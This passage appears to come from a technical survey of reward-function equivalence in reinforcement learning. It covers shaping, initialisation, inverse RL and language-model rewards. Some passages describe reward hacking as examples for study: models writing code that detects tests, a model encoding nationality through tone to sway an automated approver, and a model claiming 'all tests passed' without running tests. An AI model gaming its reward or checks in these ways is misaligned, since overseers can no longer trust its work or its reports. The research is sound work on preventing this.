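The experimenters also varied the planning horizon and the quality of the approval in this environment. Longer horizons made the exploit more likely, but with noisier approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, the agent performed well without the exploit at some horizons. In the desk example, looking just one step further would make the clerk favour asking under R_record.

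MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for early 2025 systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

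Their last experiment on loans shows that an action score can bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval in place of an overseer's judgment. The trained model soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. The approval was still a score for an action, and training was still myopic, but the score now depended on what happened after the action.

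Any reward on consequences can be included in an action score this way, since the action value Q(s,a) is a function of the state and action. Using a score of the form r(s,a) therefore isn't enough to make an agent indifferent to consequences. Its indifference depends on how the score is computed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend basing the score on the overseer's predictions instead of on observed outcomes.

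## Why equivalent rewards can train an agent differently

The equivalence results so far compare policies by their exact expected returns. A learning agent doesn't have access to those returns. It receives one reward at a time, updates its estimates, uses them to choose its next action, and stops when the training budget runs out. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether a shaped task's solutions also solve the original task from whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The theorems answer the first question, but theory is much less useful for the second.

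R_record uses a flag in the state to reward each ask one step late. Every trajectory has the same return under R_record as under R_ask, but a clerk who learns from experience gets no reward at the first ask, so the two reward functions can train the clerk differently.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Q-learning* is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

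Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the step size α is a fraction such as 0.1. The target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), combines a real reward with the agent's own estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another *bootstrapping*.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential shaping affects this algorithm in the same way as a different starting table. Suppose one learner receives shaped rewards and starts from a table Q. Another receives the plain rewards and starts from Q′ = Q + Φ, so each state's potential is added to the estimates for all its actions. If both go through the same steps, their tables always differ by exactly Φ:

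1. Before the first step, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) by construction.
2. If this still holds before some later step, the second learner's error (the bracket in the update rule) is r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s,a) − Φ(s).
3. Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it comes out of the maximum. The error is then r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), which is the first learner's error on the shaped reward.
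4. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the relation still holds after the step.

Adding Φ(s) changes the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them are also the same for both learners. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on these differences. They include taking the action with the highest estimate (the greedy rule), doing so except for an occasional random action (ε-greedy), and choosing with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the estimates (softmax). With any of these rules, the two learners behave identically.

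We can check this on the clerk's first ask at Desk, when the flag is unset. The potential that turns R_ask into R_record is −2 in flagged states and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward | Starting values | Target for the first ask |
|---|---|---|
| R_record | 0 everywhere | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| R_ask | −2 in flagged states, 0 elsewhere | 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 |
| R_ask | 0 everywhere | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

With α = 0.1, the learner in the last row raises its estimate for asking to 0.1 and now prefers to ask. The other two learners still have equal estimates for asking and skipping.

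The next step can make things worse if the ask left the clerk at Desk with the flag set and the clerk then skips. R_record gives 2 on that step, so with zero starting values the estimate for skipping there rises to 0.2, while the estimate for asking is still 0. The skip gets the credit for the ask before it. A greedy clerk will never ask in that state again, and can earn at most 1.23 instead of 1.6. Occasional random actions would eventually correct the mistake.

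Wiewiora's result extends to related algorithms that store their estimates in tables, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks or for methods of choosing actions that depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Müller and Kudenko add that no starting table is equivalent to a potential that changes during training.

### How starting values steer exploration

Adding a constant to every reward can change which actions a learner tries. Suppose a greedy clerk starts with every estimate at 0 and skips first. If we add 1 to every reward in R_ask, the skip gives 1, its estimate rises to 0.1, and the clerk never tries asking. If we subtract 1 instead, the estimate for skipping falls to −0.1, and the clerk asks on the next visit. Both changes leave the policy order the same.

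Adding b to every reward has the same effect as lowering all the starting values by b/(1−γ). *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to neural networks. A positive shift makes untried actions look bad, which is useful when an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and can't test its guesses. A negative shift makes untried actions look good, which encourages exploration. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a bonus for rarely visited states did. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had already proposed a negative shift to encourage exploration.

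A badly chosen potential can greatly slow learning without changing the optimal policy. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

Even ideal shaping, which should make a task easy, can hinder learning if the agent's starting values are poorly chosen. Shaping with the optimal value function gives every optimal action an average reward of 0 and every other action less. Müller and Kudenko tried this on a 25 × 25 grid. Q-learning soon found the way to the goal with starting values of 0, but with starting values of 1 or −1 it still hadn't found it after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action the agent tries turns out worse than it estimated, so it has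 to try them all, perhaps many times. At −1, a bad action can look better than the untried ones as soon as the agent has tried it.

The first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1−γ) times the starting value. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, chosen so that the first update raises the estimates for steps towards the goal but not for other steps. They tested this on a grid with starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When the goal was the only source of reward, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting value.

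When every step gave −1 instead, the matching constant was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, but its five runs either converged very quickly or not at all. The constant made the potentials very negative, so ending an episode anywhere gave a large shaping reward, even if the episode ended only because it reached the 250-step limit. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a square where this had happened. According to Müller and Kudenko, random exploration would eventually stop this if training continued indefinitely.

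The constant also mattered when agents used neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, the agent solved the task reliably over ten runs with only two of the tested constants, and the better of the two cancelled the reward of −1 per step. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, every positive constant led to almost complete failure.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a small AI model that compares images of the task. Wrong comparisons could change the best policy if the learned scores were used as the reward, but they only slow learning when the scores are used as a potential. Müller and Kudenko still keep the potential below 0.9 when the goal gives a reward of 1, so that reaching the goal earns a positive shaped reward. This limit helps the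 agent learn, although the invariance theorem doesn't require it.

### Large constants, scale and noise

Added constants cause a second problem for learners that approximate values. Adding 100 to every reward in R_ask raises the optimal action values at Desk from 1.6 and 0.4 to 201.6 and 200.4. The gap is still 1.2, but a 1% error in either estimate now exceeds it.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in tasks that never end. A policy's value in any state is its average reward per step divided by 1−γ, plus a remainder that depends on the state. Only the remainder helps the agent choose actions, but the first part can be far larger. The paper's method, called *centering*, removes most of the first part by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward.

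In one test, an agent decided which jobs to accept for a group of servers, and the experimenters added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Over 50 runs, ordinary Q-learning learned at quite different speeds depending on the number added, while Q-learning with centering behaved almost identically in all five versions. With a discount factor of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it.

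Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to all rewards in 15 simulated robot tasks that continue indefinitely. They trained four common algorithms on each task, with ten runs of 3 million steps each. The shift lowered average performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and in 13 the trained agent did worse than one acting at random, but centering the rewards removed the harm.

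Centering can change which policies are best in tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze where the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Centering turns every reward into 0, so all policies become equally good.

Scaling the rewards affects only some learners. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies every estimate by 10. A greedy agent then acts as before, but a softmax agent with a fixed temperature chooses the action with the highest estimate more often. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in proportion to the returns they observe, so multiplying the rewards by 10 acts like multiplying the step size by 10. Sun and colleagues note that dividing the step size by the same factor can compensate.

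S′-redistribution affects learning mainly by adding noise. Asking could give a reward of 501 when it leads to Filed and −499 when it doesn't. The average is still 1, but with α = 0.1 a single ask moves the estimate by about 50.

### Learning from delayed rewards

With one-step bootstrapping, each update carries information about a reward back only one step. R_record delays each reward by one step, which is enough to mislead an agent early in training but easy to overcome. Longer delays are much harder to overcome; Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. An agent can instead wait for the whole return before updating, but that return also includes the randomness of every later step.

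Some learners add up the rewards over n steps. Shaping changes this sum by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term can depend on the agent's actions. When n = 1, asking at Desk with the flag unset gives 1 under R_ask and 0 under R_record. A learner that adds its estimated value of the last state recovers the missing reward, but only once that estimate is accurate.

Delay does lasting damage if the learner can't see the flag. Suppose the reward is R_record, but the clerk's value estimates distinguish only Desk from Filed, and the clerk currently almost always asks. In the long run, the flag is set on about half of all steps that begin at Desk and on nearly all that begin at Filed, so the average rewards are about 1 and 2. One-step bootstrapping then gives

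V(Desk) = 1 + 0.5 × (½ V(Desk) + ½ V(Filed))

V(Filed) = 2 + 0.5 × V(Desk),

so V(Desk) = 2.4 and V(Filed) = 3.2. The estimates at Desk are 2.4 for asking and 1 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 2.6 for skipping. Skipping looks better because it leads to Filed more reliably, and Filed looks valuable because the clerk collects the rewards for earlier questions there. More data won't help. The same method applied to R_ask gives the correct values of 1.6 and 0.4, and a learner that used whole returns under R_record would also prefer asking.

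RUDDER addresses delayed rewards by taking a task that gives its whole reward at the end of an episode and moving that reward back to the steps that caused it. This redistributes reward over time, whereas S′-redistribution does so over next states. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start. Moving the reward keeps the total for each episode the same, so the new process is return-equivalent to the original and has the same optimal policies.

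The ideal redistribution gives each step the change in expected return that it brought about:

q(sₜ,aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁),

where q is the action value under the original delayed reward, without discounting. The expected future reward is then always zero, and the learner can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward. To approximate this, they train a neural network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions so far, and use the change in its prediction at each step as the reward. On artificial tasks, the method was exponentially faster than several standard methods, including potential shaping. On Atari video games, it improved the scores of a common algorithm, especially in games with delayed rewards.

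Going from R_record to R_ask is a small case of the same idea, with an adjustment for discounting. It also illustrates a problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. For a delayed reward to depend only on the current state, the state has to store what the agent did earlier, as the flag does. A network that predicts returns can then base its prediction on the flag alone and not on the ask that set it, so the ask gets no credit.

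Later methods redistribute returns more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides each episode's return equally among its steps and another that fits rewards to random parts of the episode.

### Bonuses that are safe but unhelpful

A method can preserve the optimal policy but fail to speed up learning. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, examined the method mentioned earlier that converts any reward into action-dependent advice but can change the optimal policy. They derived a correction that preserves the optimal policy, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative adds the advice directly to the agent's choices and gradually reduces its influence to zero.

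Forbes and colleagues found similar trade-offs in experiments on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents never scored when trained with the method that deducts all exploration bonuses on the last step of an episode. Because of discounting, the deduction for an early bonus grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last.

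Deducting each bonus after a fixed delay worked better, and shorter delays did best in a series of single runs. But even with a delay of one step, as in R_record, agents did significantly worse over ten runs than with the uncorrected bonus. A version of Behboudian and colleagues' alternative did well at first, then got worse as the bonus faded. Forbes and colleagues had the most success with a version of their own method that introduces its correction gradually. This version beat the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038), but it offers little protection against a harmful bonus early in training.

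### The algorithm or the objective

One could argue that these differences in training concern algorithms, not objectives. Wiewiora's theorem supports this view, since it shows that changing an agent's starting estimates can exactly cancel the effect of shaping. Centering also supports it, since it removes the learning problems caused by adding a constant to the reward without changing what the designer wants. Even a single reward can train two agents differently if they start from different estimates, so a difference in training can't by itself show that two rewards are different objectives.

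The reply is also right about the end result of thorough training. Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. Two rewards with the same optimal policies then lead to equally good behaviour, and shaping affects only how long this takes. Naik and colleagues likewise say the problem with constants is more about learning speed than convergence.

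Real training often doesn't meet these conditions. Forbes and colleagues' guarantee, for example, assumes that the algorithm won't settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. The clerk who can't see the flag breaks a different condition, because the estimates converge to the wrong values however long training lasts.

Limited training matters even in very simple tasks. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that tries to choose a target number. Its choices follow a bell curve of fixed width, and training moves the curve's centre using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. A *dense* reward falls steadily with the squared distance from the target, while a *sparse* reward is close to zero except near the target.

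In the simplest version, the two rewards rank all the policies this agent can learn in the same order, since a centre closer to the target is always better. But they differ in how much better it is. Vastola and colleagues show that average training time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance under the dense reward and exponentially with its square under the sparse one. By their formulas, starting six widths from the target instead of four lengthens training by about a tenth with the dense reward, and multiplies it by nearly 9,000 with the sparse one. (The width here combines the spread of the agent's choices with the size of the target.)

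If larger numbers also take more effort, the sparse reward can have two local optima, one near the target and one near zero. An agent that starts too far from the target may then learn to make no effort, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. More training with the same method doesn't help on average, because every small change from there lowers the expected reward. Predicting what such an agent will do requires knowing where it started as well as which reward it had.

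## What happens when the environment changes

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want, then simulated their choices under other taxes. By these estimates, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Predictions like this need a reward function, because past behaviour alone doesn't show how people would respond to new conditions. But many reward functions explain past behaviour equally well, and they can lead to different predictions.

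For example, R_ask and R_desk rank all policies the same way in the original office, but they would not if asking always led to Filed. R_ask would then still favour asking by 1 at every visit to Desk, while R_desk would give every policy the same return.

The next table shows how often a maximum-entropy clerk asks at Desk under three rewards. The first is R_ask, and the second is R_desk multiplied by 6. The third is the log-policy, which rewards each action with the logarithm of how often the clerk used to choose it.

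| Office | R_ask | 6 × R_desk | Log-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Asking always leads to Filed | 73% | 50% | 75% |
| Asking leads to Filed, skipping leaves the clerk at Desk | 68% | 6% | 75% |

Observing the clerk in the original office, for however long, could not distinguish these rewards, but their predictions for the third office range from 6% to 75%. The log-policy gives the same prediction in every office. Its value, including the entropy bonus, is 0 in every state under any dynamics, so the clerk has no reason to prefer one next state to another and chooses actions with the same probabilities as before.

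### Which rewrites are still safe

Whether a rewrite of a reward preserves the policy order in a new environment depends on whether it used the old transition probabilities.

| Change to the reward | Is it still safe after the dynamics change? |
|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes |
| Potential shaping that depends on the actual next state | Yes, if the discount factor stays the same |
| Potential shaping averaged into r(s,a) | Not in general |
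| S′-redistribution | Not in general |
| Changes to impossible moves | Only if those moves stay impossible |

Shaping appears twice because a reward r(s,a) can't depend on the next state, so it can include shaping only as an average over the next states under the original dynamics. Suppose an analyst infers a reward of 3 for asking at Desk, 4 for skipping there and −8 for either action at Filed. This is R_ask shaped with a potential of 8 at Filed and averaged in this way. In the original office, asking is still better than skipping by 1.2. But if asking always led to Filed, both actions would lead to the same place, and skipping would be better by 1.

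Removing an action is a milder change, because the remaining actions have the same effects as before. Shaping and redistribution still preserve the order of the remaining policies. Van der Laan and colleagues study one such case, where the agent chooses a new policy from a restricted set of actions.

### When the clerk can forge the record

R_record, the rewrite of R_ask that rewards a flag, depends on the flag being accurate. Suppose the office gets a stamp that sets the flag without the clerk asking a question and leaves the clerk at Desk. Under R_ask, always stamping returns 0, and always asking is still best, with a return of 1.6. Under R_record, always stamping returns 2, so the best policy never asks a question.

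This is consistent with the safety of potential shaping. The shaping that turns R_ask into R_record has a potential of −2 when the flag is set. For the new action, it would give −1 for stamping when the flag is unset and 1 when it is set. R_record gives 0 and 2, which is 1 more in each case. In an office with a stamp, R_record is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1 for each question and 1 for each use of the stamp.

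A designer could repair R_record by deducting 1 for each stamp, but that would again score an action, and the designer would have to know about the stamp in advance. R_ask needs no repair as long as whatever computes the reward can observe the question itself. If it can only read a record of the question, forgery is a problem for R_ask too.

### How wrong the reward can become

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution can give the expected reward any value wherever the transition probabilities change. For any old and new probabilities, we can assign any target number L(s,a) to each state-action pair whose probabilities differ. For any true reward, some S′-redistribution of it under the old probabilities then has an expected value of exactly L(s,a) under the new ones for all of these pairs.

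The proof needs only two linear equations for each such state and action. Write the old and new probabilities of the next states as vectors p and q, and the rewards for those next states as a vector x. The equations are

p · x = the true expected reward, and q · x = L(s,a).

Two different probability vectors can't be multiples of each other, because the entries of each add up to 1. They are therefore linearly independent, and the equations always have a solution.

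In the desk example, let x be the reward when asking leads to Filed and y the reward when it leaves the clerk at Desk. Redistribution must keep the average at 1, so x + y = 2. If asking always leads to Filed in the new office, its expected reward there is x. An analyst could infer x = −100 and y = 102, which fits all the old behaviour but makes asking look terrible there.

The result applies to every data source computable from action values, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, because these can distinguish reward functions that differ by redistribution.

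The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the expected reward for an action can change by at most M times the sum of the absolute changes in its outcome probabilities. For example, with rewards between −2 and 2, raising the chance that asking leads to Filed from 50% to 51% changes the expected reward by at most 0.04. Small changes in the probabilities are therefore dangerous mainly when the inferred rewards can be extreme.

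The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state. Assuming a reward of the form r(s,a) avoids the theorem's problem because it makes redistribution impossible, but it still allows the averaged shaping that was enough to reverse the best action in the earlier example.

### Watching in more than one environment

Data from a second environment can rule out rewards that the first allows. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the transition probabilities and observe how the demonstrator responds. A learner with enough control over the environment to try any dynamics recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. For a learner limited to a fixed set of environments, they show that choosing each new environment greedily is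 within logarithmic factors of the best strategy.

Two environments can be enough if the demonstrator maximizes entropy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that each environment gives its own formula for the same reward:

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(S′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(S′)].

The analyst knows the policies, the discount factors and the transition probabilities, so only the two value functions are unknown. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

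The original office and the one where asking always leads to Filed pass this test. If two candidate rewards fit the behaviour in both offices, they differ by averaged shaping in each office, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. The equations for skipping and for Filed are the same in both offices, so Φ₁ and Φ₂ must be equal. Asking has different effects in the two offices, so its equation can hold in both only if the potential is the same at Desk and Filed. The candidates therefore differ only by a constant.

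Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the condition as a test on the matrix of coefficients of the unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If two demonstrators share an environment but have different discount factors, identifiability depends on whether the actions differ enough in where they lead. The desk example also passes this test, so a patient clerk and an impatient one in the same office would be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

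These results assume that the demonstrators share one reward r(s,a). A reward that depends on the next state, such as R_file, doesn't fit this assumption. Batra points out that such a reward induces different state-action rewards under different dynamics, so an analyst who fitted one r(s,a) to both offices would be using the wrong model.

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If the clerk gets an extra reward on sunny days, we can't detect it from the clerk's behavior, because the weather is the same under every policy.

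This ambiguity is harmless as long as the clerk can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular third environment, which is that watching a demonstrator there must add no information about the reward. In a grid with 400 states and random wind, four demonstrators with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns, although the reward was still not identifiable. In a model of a firm's investments, assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features made it fully identifiable, but this requires choosing the right features.

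The rank test gives only a yes or no. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each one hides. The first angle is always 0, because every environment hides an added constant. The larger the second angle, the better the recovered reward transfers. The second angle between the original office and the one where asking always leads to Filed is about 7°. Between the original and the third office, where skipping also leaves the clerk at Desk, it is about 23°. The third office would therefore be more useful to observe.

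Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments automatically. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that can't be inferred from any of the available environments, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

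One experiment used random environments with 20 states and 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the loss was 0.13 for choosing environments actively from the start, 0.20 for cycling through them and 0.24 for learning a reward in only one. Copying the demonstrator's policy from one environment, without learning a reward, gave 0.20, so learning a reward in a single environment was no better than copying.

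In a test with 100 mazes, the method often chose ones in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. The demonstrator then moved at random, which showed that the squares it could reach all had the same reward. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the relevant features and how random the demonstrator is, and their experiments cover only small environments.

### Assuming that the reward depends only on states

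If only one environment is available, the analyst can narrow the class by assuming a form for the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) assume in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward depends on the state alone. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. The classifier contains a reward on states and a separate term meant to absorb any shaping, so that the reward is free of it.

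Suppose two state rewards explain the same maximum-entropy behaviour. They differ by γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, and this difference can't depend on the action because neither reward does. If the agent's actions give it enough control over the next state, all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Call two states linked if both can follow the same state. If chains of links connect all states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

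Cao and colleagues show that the links alone are not enough. If there is only one action, random transitions could link every state, but the agent's behaviour would reveal nothing about its reward function. They add a condition on how much the actions differ, which holds, for example, when all transitions are deterministic.

Fu and colleagues also state that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This is true of rewards r(s,a), but not of rewards that depend on the next state, because ordinary potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics.

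In their experiments, the assumption helped a lot. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A robot trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl and scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy copied from the original robot and 316 for training on the true reward. In a maze with a moved wall, rewards on states and actions led the agent back to its old route, which was now blocked.

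But the assumption is false for a clerk who wants R_ask. The desk example satisfies the conditions for a unique state reward, and the method would return 6 × R_desk, up to a constant. This reward fits the clerk's behaviour perfectly, so the error can't be seen in data from the original office. In the third office, the reward predicts that the clerk will ask 6% of the time, but the clerk actually asks 68% of the time.

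In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) call the state-only assumption strict and try to avoid it. They let the reward depend on actions too, but only through a learned summary that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. On four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, their method achieved higher returns than earlier adversarial methods.

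### What a trained agent does in a new setting

So far, the clerk has known the new dynamics and chosen the best policy for them. A trained agent may not do this. Even when its training reward is completely known, it may pursue something else in a new setting. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The classic example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes the experiment. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

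In CoinRun's training levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end were equivalent, so training could not favour one over the other. An analyst who infers a reward faces a similar ambiguity but needs a different remedy. CoinRun's designers already knew the reward, and knowing it more precisely would not have changed what the agent learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the problem in terms of *distinguishing levels*, in which the true goal and a proxy favour different behaviour. The risk is greatest when such levels are very rare in training but common in deployment. If one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals and the agent loses 1 point there, its average loss is only 0.001. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimise the largest loss on any level, which is still 1 in this example.

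*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's training history can predict its later goals. The agents move through mazes to find an object with a certain colour and shape, and some later train on a second object. An agent that has learned to find a red circle might look for any red object, any circle or only red circles. All three goals would have earned the same reward if no other red objects or circles appeared in training.

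### Random rewards of different forms

Choosing to score actions rather than states can affect prediction, even though one can rewrite action scores as state scores by adding a record of the action to the state. Someone who has to guess an unknown reward usually starts by treating some rewards as more likely than others, and which rewards they favor depends on the form they chose.

Suppose a clerk's day has four steps. On the first, the clerk either goes home or stays at the office. On each of the other three, the clerk either asks a question or skips. At the office, asking always produces an answer and skipping never does. At home, the clerk sees the same wall either way. The clerk must stay at the office for eight of the nine possible sequences of observations, but for only half of the 16 possible sequences of actions.

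Now give each outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The best outcome is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that staying is optimal is just a proportion:

| What the value depends on | Chance that staying is best |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions | 8/16 = 50% |
| The last observation only | 2/3 = 67% |
| The whole sequence of observations | 8/9 = 89% |

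The middle row has three possible last observations, and two of them require staying. With longer days, the last row approaches 100%, because the number of sequences at the office doubles with every step while home still has only one. The first row stays at 50%. Random values therefore tend to favour keeping options open when they are assigned to observations, but not when they are assigned to action sequences.

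A version of this argument works without choosing a distribution. For any assignment of values to the nine observation sequences, staying is optimal (possibly tied with going home) in at least 8/9 of the possible rearrangements of those values. For action sequences, as many rearrangements favour staying as favour going home.

If each observation includes the last action, the last row becomes the first, because the clerk could then see a different sequence at home for every choice of actions. Any value on the old observations still has an exact equivalent on the new ones, but that equivalent gives all eight sequences at home the same value. Independent random draws from a continuous distribution would almost never produce eight equal values, so a random reward in one form is not a random reward in the other.

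Simplicity changes in the same way. "See as many answers as possible" is a short rule about observations. Written as a rule about actions alone, it also has to specify which actions produce answers. For the clerk in the first table, an analyst who prefers simple state rewards would choose 6 × R_desk, and one who prefers simple action scores would choose R_ask.

The main objection to these counts is that nobody draws objectives at random. Designers write rewards for a purpose, and training produces some goals more often than others. The rearrangement argument doesn't assume a distribution over values, but it gives probabilities only if all rearrangements are equally likely. If nine in ten of the objectives that training produces rank going home first, nine in ten of the resulting clerks will go home, even though most rearrangements of their values favour staying.

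## Rewards in language model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the new token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker, and there is usually no discounting.

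In text generation, the state already includes every earlier action, so it doesn't need an extra flag like the one that recorded a question in the clerk's office. A reward for adding a token is therefore also a reward for the resulting text, given on the same step. S′-redistribution can't change the reward, because each action has only one possible next state.

Rewards can also differ in when they are given. An *outcome reward* scores only the finished answer, for example by checking the solution to a maths problem. A *process reward* scores each step, such as each line of the solution. In plain text, every process reward is a shaped version of some outcome reward. Let Φ be the total of the step scores so far, with Φ = 0 once the answer is finished, and let the outcome reward be the full total, given at the end. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to this outcome reward recovers each step score. This works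 because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the state determines the total so far. Whether a process reward sets the same objective as a given outcome reward therefore depends on the total of its step scores for each finished answer.

If the model can use tools, such as web search or code execution, part of the next state comes from outside and may be random, so redistribution is possible again. The text may also leave out part of the state, as when a command deletes a file without reporting it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains a model to solve maths problems with tools and gives each trajectory a single reward from a rule-based checker. If such a checker read only the transcript, a model could earn the reward by writing "all tests passed" without running any tests, much as the clerk could use the stamp. A checker that ran the tests itself would catch this.

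### The best policy under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to get a high score r(x,y) for its answer y to a prompt x, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. For each prompt, the objective is

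Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the sum runs over all answers y and KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This *KL divergence* is 0 when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

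Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of 0 when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

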